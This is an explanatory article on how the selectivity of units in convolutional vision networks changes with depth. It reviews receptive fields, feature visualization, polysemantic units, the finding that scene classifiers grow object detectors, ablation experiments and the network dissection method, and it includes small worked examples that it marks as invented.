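# How the selectivity of units changes with layer depth in convolutional vision networks

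## Units, layers and what it means for a unit to be selective

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to recognize what an image shows. It passes the image through a sequence of layers, each made of units that respond to some patterns and not to others. Training sets the weights of every unit. No one chooses in advance which pattern a unit will respond to, so researchers have to inspect the trained network to find out.

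A unit is selective to the degree that it responds to one kind of input and not to others. Researchers disagree about how selectivity changes from early layers (nearest the image) to late layers (nearest the output). They disagree partly about the networks themselves, but a good part of the disagreement arises because they use "selective" for several different measurements.

### Layers, units and receptive fields

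A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, to its input. The layer places a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each input value by the weight over it, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole input. The results form a grid called the activation map, with high values wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. A unit is one such filter applied at every position of the image. Researchers also call it a channel, and many call it a neuron, although some use "neuron" only for the filter at a single position.

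Four networks recur in this research. AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, whose units have no position in the image and each draw on all of it. VGG-16 (2014) has thirteen convolutional and three fully connected layers, and uses only small 3×3 filters. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers and runs filters of different sizes side by side in blocks called inception modules. ResNet-50 (2015) has 50 layers, with shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. The standard version of each network was trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories.

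AlexNet's first layer has 96 units. Each unit has 363 weights, in an 11 × 11 grid for each of the three colour channels, and produces a 55 × 55 activation map. Units in later layers take the maps of earlier units as input, so a later unit can respond to an arrangement of edges, and a unit further on can respond to a combination of those arrangements.

The region of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position is its receptive field. It grows with depth, and for a network with a single path from input to output Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width *r* in closed form:

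*r* = 1 + Σ (*k*ₗ − 1) × (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁)

Here *k*ₗ is the width of the filter in layer *l*, *s*ₗ is the number of positions the filter moves at each step, and the sum runs over all layers up to the one in question. In AlexNet, the receptive field grows quickly. The first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time. The next layer is a pooling layer, which keeps only the highest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, for a total of 19. Pooling moves two positions at a time, so one step in the following layer corresponds to eight pixels of the image, and the 5 × 5 filters there add 4 × 8 = 32 more. After the last pooling layer, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide, in an image 227 pixels wide. The corresponding width is 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, which is wider than the images ResNet-50 usually receives. In InceptionV1, several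 paths lead to the same layer, so units at the same depth can have receptive fields of different sizes.

These are upper limits, and the part of the image that actually drives a unit is smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it in two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to recognize objects and the other scenes such as bedrooms and restaurants. For each unit, they took the images that produced the strongest responses, made about 5,000 copies of each image with a small patch covering a different spot in every copy, and recorded how much the response changed.

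| Layer of the scene network | Units | Size of activation map | Receptive field by formula (pixels) | Receptive field as measured (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

The object network gave nearly the same sizes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same shortfall and showed that influence falls off from the centre of the field in a bell curve. Pixels near the centre have more paths through the network to the unit.

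Some of the change with depth therefore follows from the architecture alone. A unit whose receptive field is 19 pixels wide cannot respond to a dog's head that fills half the picture, however it is trained. A late unit's receptive field is large enough to cover the head, but the unit may still respond to something else, such as a patch of fur.

### Two ways of inspecting a unit

The simplest method is to look at a unit's top-activating images. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network, ranks them by the highest value on the unit's activation map, and looks for a common theme among the top images, often after cropping each one to the region responsible. Studies differ in how many top images they use. Zhou and colleagues showed people the top 60 for each unit, while *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) used the top 1,000 out of 50,000.

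The method can only find what the image set contains. *DUNE* (2026), a recent method for separating the different things a unit responds to, still starts from top-activating image regions, and according to its description, the choice of image set determines which concepts it can extract. People are also quick to see themes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a language-model experiment in which random combinations of units had top examples with a coherent pattern about as often as trained units did. A coherent set of top images is therefore fairly weak evidence that the unit is special within the network.

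Feature visualization generates an image that excites a unit, so it needs no image set. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's response, changes the pixels to increase that response, and repeats. It searches for the image *x* that maximizes *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*), where *a* is the unit's response and *R* is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without some such constraint, the procedure usually produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but shows nothing recognizable. If the penalty is very strong, the image may reflect the researcher's idea of a natural image more than what the unit responds to.

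An optimized image contains only what raised the unit's response, whereas top-activating images also contain whatever tends to appear alongside it. If a unit responds to fur, its top images will be full of dogs, and a person who looks at them may well label the unit "dog". But a single optimized image can also mislead. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the image for one InceptionV1 unit had eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. When the optimization had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The top-activating images were consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The two methods are most useful together because each can expose the other's errors.

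### Kind, reliability and mixing

"Does selectivity rise with depth?" runs together three questions about a unit.

Units detect things at different levels of abstraction, from edges and textures to wheels and kitchens. Zhou and colleagues had people assign each unit's theme to one of six groups, ordered from simple elements and colours through textures, surfaces, object parts and objects to scenes. A unit higher on this scale is not necessarily more selective in the ordinary sense, since a detector of horizontal lines can be as exact as a detector of kitchens. Readers can easily mistake a report of more object units in late layers for a report of more selective units.

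It also matters how reliably a unit detects what it is described as detecting. This depends on how many of the unit's strong responses fit the description and how many of the images that fit the description produce a strong response. Checking the top 60 images tests only the first of these, and only for the very strongest responses. A unit described as a dog detector could pass this check perfectly and still miss most dogs, or respond moderately to thousands of images without a dog in them.

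The remaining question is how many unrelated things the unit also detects. Most of the field's specialized terms are about this question.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a feature pure if it responds to a single property of the image, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Their standard example of a polysemantic unit is one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attribute such units to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. More recent papers often use "monosemantic" instead of "pure". In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) treat monosemanticity as a matter of degree.

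A multifaceted unit responds to several cases that look different. In Olah and colleagues' usage, this includes polysemantic units as well as units whose cases belong together, such as one that responds to a dog's head seen from the left and from the right. A unit can therefore be both pure and multifaceted. To draw the facets separately, Nguyen and colleagues group a unit's top images by similarity, average the images nearest the centre of each group, and start the optimization from each average in turn. For the "grocery store" output unit, one of the resulting pictures showed rows of produce and another showed a shop front. They saw no clearly different facets in AlexNet's first two layers and increasingly different ones from the third layer on. They chose the pictures by hand to show variety, so the observation indicates the direction of the change but not its rate. It also doesn't show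 whether later units mix more concepts, because a unit that responds to both a close-up of an ostrich and a distant pair of ostriches has more than one facet but still responds only to ostriches.

It is not always easy to tell whether the things a unit responds to are related. One unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer responds to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest "something underwater" as a description, which would make the unit pure. They also consider that it may combine separate concepts, and two further methods of analysis did not settle which description is right. Any count of polysemantic units involves many such decisions.

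The term "mixed selectivity" comes from neuroscience. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) traces it to *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013), which reported cells in the prefrontal cortex tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Neuroscientists call the mixing linear if the response to a combination is the sum of the responses to its parts, and nonlinear otherwise. If a cell fires 10 times a second more for red and 5 times more for a circle, then 15 more for a red circle is linear mixing and 30 more is nonlinear mixing. The variables in such experiments can be related, and a cell that mixes them may be useful because it registers a particular combination. A unit for cats and cars differs from such a cell because either one excites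 it alone. In vision networks, mixed selectivity is the broadest of these terms and covers any unit that responds to several things, related or not.

Vaccari and colleagues also warn that some cells that look selective may be mixed cells that nobody has tested on enough variables. The same applies to artificial networks, because calling a unit purely selective means claiming that nothing else activates it. Even for their best-studied units, the curve detectors of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out some rare second kind of image that also produces a response.

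### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a researcher tests three units on 1,000 image patches. Of the patches, 100 show a curve, 100 show a dog's head facing left, 100 show a dog's head facing right, 100 show a cat's face, 100 show the front of a car, and the other 500 show something else. For each unit, the researcher keeps the 100 patches that produce the strongest responses.

| | Curve unit | Dog-head unit | Cat-and-car unit |
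|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest patches | 90 curves, 10 other | 35 heads facing left, 35 facing right, 30 other | 48 cat faces, 47 car fronts, 5 other |
| Kind of thing | simple element | object part | object part |
| Reliability: patches that fit the full description | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Mixing: number of unrelated things | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of different-looking cases | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ranked by kind, the dog-head and cat-and-car units tie for first and the curve unit is last. Ranked by reliability, the cat-and-car unit is first, the curve unit second and the dog-head unit last. Ranked by mixing, the curve and dog-head units tie for first because both are pure, and the cat-and-car unit is last. A researcher who measured mixing by counting the different-looking cases a unit responds to would rank the dog-head unit level with the cat-and-car unit, mistaking tolerance of pose for mixing.

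The reliability of the cat-and-car unit also depends on its label. The unit scores 95% as a detector of "cat face or car front". If a method allows only one concept per unit, the label has to be "cat face", and the score drops to 48%, the lowest of the three, which makes the unit look unreliable when it is actually responding to two concepts.

Suppose an early layer consists entirely of units like the curve unit, and a late layer is half dog-head units and half cat-and-car units. The early layer detects simple elements, while the late layer detects object parts. Average reliability falls from 90% in the early layer to 82.5% in the late one, or to 59% if each unit gets only one label. The average number of unrelated things per unit rises from 1 to 1.5. Using correct measurements of these same two layers, one researcher could report that deeper units detect more meaningful things, another that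 depth makes little difference, and a third that deeper units respond to more unrelated things.

### Three views

One view is that units become more interpretable with depth, as detectors of colours and textures give way to detectors of objects. This view rests on Zhou and colleagues' scene classifier and on network dissection, a later method that labels each unit with the human concept it best matches. A rival view, from Olah and colleagues' analysis of InceptionV1, is that early layers hold clean detectors of edges and curves, while later layers hold more units that respond to unrelated things. A third view, from strict tests of single units, is that hidden units are only weakly selective for object categories at any depth, and that looking only at their strongest responses makes them seem like sharp detectors.

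## The view that depth brings object detectors: evidence from scene classifiers

The view that units become more interpretable with depth began with a network trained to recognize places. Its training photographs were labeled only by scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and not by the objects in them. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found many units in its last convolutional layer that responded to particular objects, more than they found in a network trained on objects.

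### Two networks with one design

The two networks share AlexNet's design. One learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories, and the other learned to sort 2.4 million Places photographs into 205 scene categories. The object network classified 57.4% of new images correctly, and the scene network 50.0%. Because the layers, filter sizes and theoretical receptive fields are the same, a consistent difference between the networks' units has to come from training. A study of a single network can't separate the effects of training and architecture.

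Zhou and colleagues first ran about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half of them photographs of objects and half of scenes, and noted which 100 images activated each layer most strongly. In pool2, object photographs made up 55 of the top 100 for the object network and 47 for the scene network, close to their share of the whole set. The difference became clear at conv4, and in fc7, the second fully connected layer, the counts were 78 and 24. By this measure the early layers of the two networks are very similar, but a finding about late layers may hold only for networks trained on a similar task.

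### What the scene network needs in an image

The next experiment tested how much of an image the scene network needed to classify it correctly. An algorithm divided a correctly classified image into regions and removed them one by one until the network misclassified it, always choosing the region whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least. The remaining regions were roughly the minimum the network needed.

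To find out which objects remained, Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure on images from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named every object. The bed remained in 87% of the minimal bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the minimal bookstore images, paintings in 81% of the art gallery images and carousels in 75% of the amusement park images.

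The network's classification therefore depends heavily on a few informative objects, but this doesn't show that any single unit detects beds. The network could produce the same result by recognizing beds from a combination of edges and fabric textures, spread over a hundred units that each also respond to many other things. To decide between these possibilities, the researchers had to look at the units one at a time.

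### How people labelled the units

People can judge what a unit responds to only if they know which part of the image activates it. Zhou and colleagues therefore cropped each image to the unit's measured receptive field.

The fields they measured fill 94% of the theoretical width in pool1 but only 37% in pool5. Luo and colleagues explain that the gap widens because, in a simple stack of *n* similar layers, the theoretical width grows in proportion to *n*, while the width of the area with real influence grows only in proportion to √*n*. Going from 4 layers to 16 makes the theoretical width about four times as large but only doubles the width of the influential area. AlexNet's filters and pooling layers move several positions at a time, unlike those in a simple stack, so the rule predicts the direction of the change but not the exact figures.

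The measured width also varies a good deal between units in a late layer, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels in pool5 compared with 1.6 pixels in pool1. The average width in pool5 is 72 pixels in an image 227 pixels wide, so a typical unit can cover a lamp or a head but only part of a bed that fills the frame.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at each unit's top 60 cropped segments. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the segments that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of the six groups. Each set also contained three planted images that did not belong, and workers could not submit the task without marking them.

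The precision of a unit is the percentage of its segments that fit the theme. In slides for a talk, Zhou and colleagues give examples from pool5: a unit labelled "legs" had a precision of 96%, one labelled "ocean" 93%, "lamps" 84%, "pool table" 70% and "dinner table" 60%. The study set the threshold for a good detector at 75%, so the last two units fell short.

### Kind changes with depth, precision hardly does

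According to the labels, more units in pool1 and pool2 responded to simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue, while more units in conv4 and pool5 responded to objects and scenes. Both networks showed this shift, but it was larger in the scene network than in the object network.

Precision did not follow the same trend, as about 60% of the units in every layer passed the 75% mark. That share should have risen with depth if deeper units were also cleaner, and fallen if they were much more mixed. A layer full of units like the invented cat-and-car unit, which scores only about half under a single label, would have had a noticeably lower share. The flat share is only mild evidence against a large rise in that kind of mixing, because a unit could still pass with 60 cat faces at the top of its ranking and car fronts just below them.

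Zhou and colleagues counted the kinds of unit only among those that passed the precision threshold, so the shift from colours to objects describes about three-fifths of each layer. The remaining units had no theme that fitted enough of their segments.

A different human test on AlexNet showed larger differences between layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, took the workers' descriptions from the earlier study and asked new raters whether each one was valid for its unit. The raters accepted the description for 59% of the units in conv1, 49% in conv2, 64% in conv3, 67% in conv4 and 76% in conv5. By this test, later units are somewhat easier to describe, though part of the rise may occur because people easily agree on a word like "lamp", while many early textures have no common name.

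The growth of receptive fields with depth explains some of the shift in the kind of feature units select for, but it can't explain the difference between the two networks, because their measured receptive fields were almost the same size.

### How the training set changes the units

The object network had more units for simple elements, colours and object parts than the scene network. Its share of part units was highest around conv4 and lower in pool5. The scene network had more units for whole objects and scenes.

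According to the talk slides, 151 of the 256 units in the scene network's pool5 layer detect objects, compared with 59 in the object network's. The paper reports 115 scene-network units that do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. By either count, the scene network has more than twice as many object detectors as the object network.

The two networks also detect different objects. In the object network, 15 pool5 units respond to dogs and several more to dogs' legs or bodies, which matches the large number of animal categories in ImageNet. The scene network has 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each lamp unit responds to a particular type of lamp rather than to lamps in general.

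The same specialization affects how useful the late layers are for other tasks. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, fed the fc7 activity of each AlexNet into a simple classifier. On a scene benchmark, the classifier was right 54.3% of the time with activity from the 205-category scene network and 42.6% with activity from the object network. On an object benchmark, it was right 45.3% of the time with the scene network and 67.0% with the object network.

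Two further findings by Zhou, Bau and colleagues suggest that the effect of the training set is general. They automatically counted the distinct concepts that units in the last convolutional layer match, and found more after training on Places than on ImageNet in several architectures, including AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. They also took an AlexNet trained on one collection and continued its training on the other. When the network moved from ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. Among those that changed, one unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. In the opposite direction, 135 units kept their concept, and several of those that changed became dog detectors.

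Most of the units that changed came to detect something that looked similar to what they had detected before. Of the 117 that changed in the move from ImageNet to Places, the researchers judged that 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colours. White fur and falling water, for example, look somewhat alike at a small scale. This suggests that an object's name often only loosely describes what a late unit computes, and that further training can use the same texture or shape to detect a different object.

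### Why scene training should produce object detectors

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of scenes. People largely define a scene by the objects in it, and the same objects turn up in many scenes. A lamp detector helps recognize bedrooms, offices and living rooms. Objects can also stand almost anywhere in a room, so a fixed template of a whole bedroom would fail on most bedrooms. Detecting each object wherever it stands and then combining the results is more efficient.

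The parts of an object, by contrast, usually keep a fairly fixed arrangement. A network could divide a face into many other parts besides the eyes, nose and mouth and recognize it equally well, so training does not favor the parts that have names. On this account, object networks may have late units that are just as useful as those of scene networks but harder to describe in words.

If object detectors arise because objects help to tell scenes apart, the number of units devoted to an object should depend more on how informative the object is than on how often it appears. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 8,220 fully labelled SUN images from the same 205 scene categories. For each category, they found the object that best distinguished it from the others, then counted how many categories each object was best for. The number of pool5 units for an object had a correlation of 0.84 with this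 count and 0.54 with the object's frequency in the images.

This is good support for the explanation, although informative objects also tend to be common ones and the comparison comes from a single network. The explanation also implies that late layers may hold the components of whatever the network has to name, which would be objects in a scene network and parts of objects in an object network. The object network fits this less neatly, since its 15 dog units detect something close to an output category several layers before the output.

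The 115 pool5 units that do not detect objects also limit the conclusion. They make up almost half the layer, so a theory of what late layers do has to account for them too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may be incompletely trained, or that they may represent scenes by texture or by parts.

### Detectors in a deeper scene classifier

AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, so it offers few depths to compare. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined all thirteen convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 scene categories. Asking workers about every unit would have been slow, so they used network dissection, which labels each unit with the concept whose image regions best overlap the unit's strongest responses. A separate computer vision model marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared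 in the images.

Most object detectors appeared in the last few layers. The table covers two of these layers, each with 512 units, and gives the number of different concepts that at least one unit in each layer matched.

| Layer | Object classes | Object parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 (the last convolutional layer) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

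The number of object classes was highest in conv5_3, and the number of parts peaked two layers earlier, in conv5_1. Between these layers the object classes almost doubled while the other groups changed little. AlexNet trained on ImageNet showed a similar order, and its part units peaked shortly before the end of the convolutional layers. A network that builds objects out of parts would produce this pattern, but the counts don't show that the object units take their input from the part units.

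These counts measure the variety of concepts that units match, not how reliably each unit matches its concept. Two units that both match "airplane" add only one class. A layer can gain classes because its units make finer distinctions, without any unit becoming more reliable. The list of concepts also favours late layers, because it has 335 object classes and 1,452 parts but only 25 materials and 11 colours, and no edges or curves. An early-layer unit that detected curves exactly would match nothing on the list. The reference model also makes mistakes, which affect the units' scores. Its outlines of objects overlap with those drawn by people by 23.4% on average.

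Bau and colleagues independently checked one unit, unit 150 of conv5_3, which matched "airplane". Airplane is not among the 365 scene categories, although airfields, runways and hangars are. They tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never been trained on, and counted every image that activated it above a fixed threshold as an airplane. The balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to airplanes and to everything else, was 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The unit clearly carries information about airplanes. But if its errors were spread evenly over the two groups, about one in seven of the other photographs would also pass the threshold, and in a collection with few airplanes these would far outnumber the real ones. A good match in network dissection doesn't guarantee precision either. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports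 precision below 75% for three units that network dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in their networks.

### Removing units

A unit could respond to snow without the network using that response. To test for this, Bau and colleagues set the output of chosen units in conv5_3 to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how well the network could tell one scene category from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

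The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered that accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 categories (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
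| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other categories showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing all the other units lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different images, so the result doesn't come from selecting units that happened to matter in the test set.

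Each scene category therefore depends on a small group of units in this layer, and the groups overlap. Units that were important for many categories matched human concepts better than units that were important for one category or none. This fits the explanation from scene structure, since a snow detector can help identify both ski resorts and glaciers. It also shows that being specific to one output category is a different property from being easy to describe.

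Removing a single unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on some categories. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed one bed-selective unit from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms, but only from 50.6% to 50.4% over all categories. For more than half the units in the layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one category. The study was a reply to Morcos and colleagues, who had found that units selective for one category were no more important to overall accuracy than other units. It confirmed that finding, but showed that overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on particular categories falls sharply.

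They also tested whether removing single units damaged particular categories more than removing mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activity, so that each new direction was a mixture of all the units, and removed these directions one at a time. This did less damage to particular categories than removing real units. In the networks they studied, then, information about a category is to some extent concentrated in single units.

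The training method affects how much a network relies on single units in a given layer. Dropout switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step. When the researchers trained an AlexNet with dropout on conv5, the largest accuracy drops from removing a single conv5 unit became much smaller, and fewer units in the layer matched a concept. Single units in conv4, the layer before, became more important to particular categories. The layer in which clear detectors appear therefore depends partly on training choices unrelated to the images or the task.

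The VGG-16 removals were all in the last convolutional layer, so they can't establish a trend with depth. They show that some late units matter, but not what those units detect. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit that responds to people wearing hats. Removing it lowers accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, presumably because the network can no longer use caps and helmets to recognize them. Bau calls such evidence circumstantial, because we can't directly observe what a classifier perceives once the unit is gone. A unit that responded both to hats and to some unrelated feature of construction sites could cause the same drop.

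## The view that depth brings interpretability: network dissection layer by layer

Network dissection labels units automatically, so it can cover layers too large for people to describe unit by unit. ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, compared with 256 in AlexNet's. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human judge with a collection of images in which every concept's location is already marked. The method runs these images through the network and requires no further training.

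Bau and colleagues define a layer's interpretability as how closely its units match human concepts. This is narrower than selectivity, because a unit can be very selective for something that has no name.

### The concepts in Broden

The marked images come from Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which combines five existing collections. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, the slides of a talk on the method by Zhou, Bau and colleagues.

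| Category | Average number of images per class | Number of classes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Generated automatically |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

The categories add up to 1,376 classes, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most other labels apply to individual pixels, each of which can have several. Broden replaces the original collection's "left front cat leg" with "cat", "leg" and the colour of the fur. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and removed 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only concepts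 with at least ten examples.

### From activation map to label

The procedure for a unit *k* has five steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Find the threshold *T*ₖ that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all the maps. In AlexNet's conv5, each map has 13 × 13 positions, so about 53,000 of the unit's 10.7 million recorded values lie above its threshold.
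3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. The marked region in image *x* is the unit's mask, *M*ₖ(*x*).
4. Compare the masks with the labelled region *L*꜀(*x*) of every concept *c*, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| ÷ Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

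5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

The bars in the formula mean the number of pixels, and both sums run over the dataset before the division. For each category, the sums include only images that have labels for that category. For a texture, they leave out an ordinary street photograph, because any stripes in it are unlabeled.

Each unit has its own threshold, so units with large and small output values can be compared on equal terms. But every unit also gets a mask of about the same total size, even if it responds weakly to everything.

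In an invented example with 20 images of 10,000 pixels each, the unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the total. People have marked 1,500 pixels as "lamp".

| Image | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels marked "lamp" | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 600 | 300 | 800 |
| B | 300 | 400 | 100 | 600 |
| C | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| D | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| The other 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
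| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 2,100 |

The IoU for "lamp" is 400 ÷ 2,100 = 0.19, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. The missed lamp in image C and the false response in image D both lower the score. If windows cover 4,000 pixels and 250 pixels of the mask lie on them, including all 200 in image D, the IoU for "window" is 250 ÷ 4,750 = 0.05, also above the 0.04 threshold. The procedure keeps only the higher-scoring label, "lamp", although a quarter of the unit's strongest responses are to windows.

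Network dissection therefore gives little information about mixing. The invented cat-and-car unit from earlier has 48% of its mask on cat faces. If cat faces cover the same total area as the mask, the unit's IoU for "cat face" is 0.32, eight times the value required to count as a detector. The number of detectors in a layer would not fall even if the layer filled up with such units.

### What an IoU score means

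IoU has an advantage over simpler scores because it penalizes concepts that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to all pets and nothing else. A score based only on how many of the unit's responses a concept covers can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because both cover them all. IoU is perfect only for "pet", because "animal" also includes many animals that don't activate the unit.

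The disadvantage is that the highest possible IoU depends on how much of the dataset a concept covers. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, even a unit that responds only to that concept can't score above 0.1. At 12.5% coverage, the highest possible IoU is 0.04, so no unit can exceed the 0.04 threshold.

This affects colours more than most concepts. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and a perfectly precise detector would score about 0.055. The online results from MIT CSAIL, where the method was developed, include a conv1 unit with the label "white" and an IoU of 0.03. It doesn't count as a detector, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it responds to things that aren't white or whether white covers too much of the dataset. This limit probably lowers detector counts more in early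 layers, which contain more colour units than late layers.

### Results by layer

In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in conv1 and conv2, and more objects and parts in conv5. The journal version of the study, by Zhou and colleagues, gives a breakdown for all five layers of the scene-trained network, including only units whose human-written descriptions other raters had accepted.

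| Category | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of these units in conv1, 44% in conv3 and 18% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 44% and then 59% across the same layers. Much of the change happens between conv2 and conv3. The number of texture units peaks in conv4, so objects don't simply replace textures as depth increases.

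Zhou and colleagues then applied network dissection to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and to selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and ResNet-152, all trained on the 365 scene categories of Places. In all four networks, later layers had more object and scene detectors. These networks combine their layers in quite different ways, so the shift towards objects is not specific to AlexNet.

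The best detectors of an object are sometimes in a layer before the last. On the project page for network dissection, Bau and colleagues show a small, hand-picked sample of ten GoogLeNet units that match houses, dogs, trains, plants or airplanes. Seven of them are in the block called inception_4e, and three are in inception_5b, the last block before the output.

### Counting concepts and counting units

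Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. Dividing this number by the number of units in the layer gives the ratio of unique detectors. A third possible measure, the share of units that pass the 0.04 threshold, does not depend on whether those units match the same concept or different ones.

The MIT CSAIL results include lists for conv1 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and for conv3 and conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. The conv5 list comes from a later point in training than the conv3 list, so the comparison between them is only approximate.

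| Layer | Units | Units above 0.04 | Share of units above 0.04 | Unique detectors | Ratio of unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (ImageNet) | 96 | 13 | 14% | 7 | 7% |
| conv3 (Places) | 384 | 101 | 26% | 38 | 10% |
| conv5 (Places) | 256 | 99 | 39% | 61 | 24% |

Almost the same number of units pass the threshold in conv3 and conv5, but those in conv5 match many more distinct concepts. Because conv5 also has a third fewer units, its ratio of concepts to units is more than twice as high. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places together has conv3 results similar to those of the Places network, with 110 passing units and 40 unique detectors.

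The number of unique detectors measures how varied a layer's matched concepts are, but it tends to be higher in layers with more units. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of width by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripling conv5 to 768 units. Accuracy hardly changed, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. A difference between two layers can therefore come from width rather than depth.

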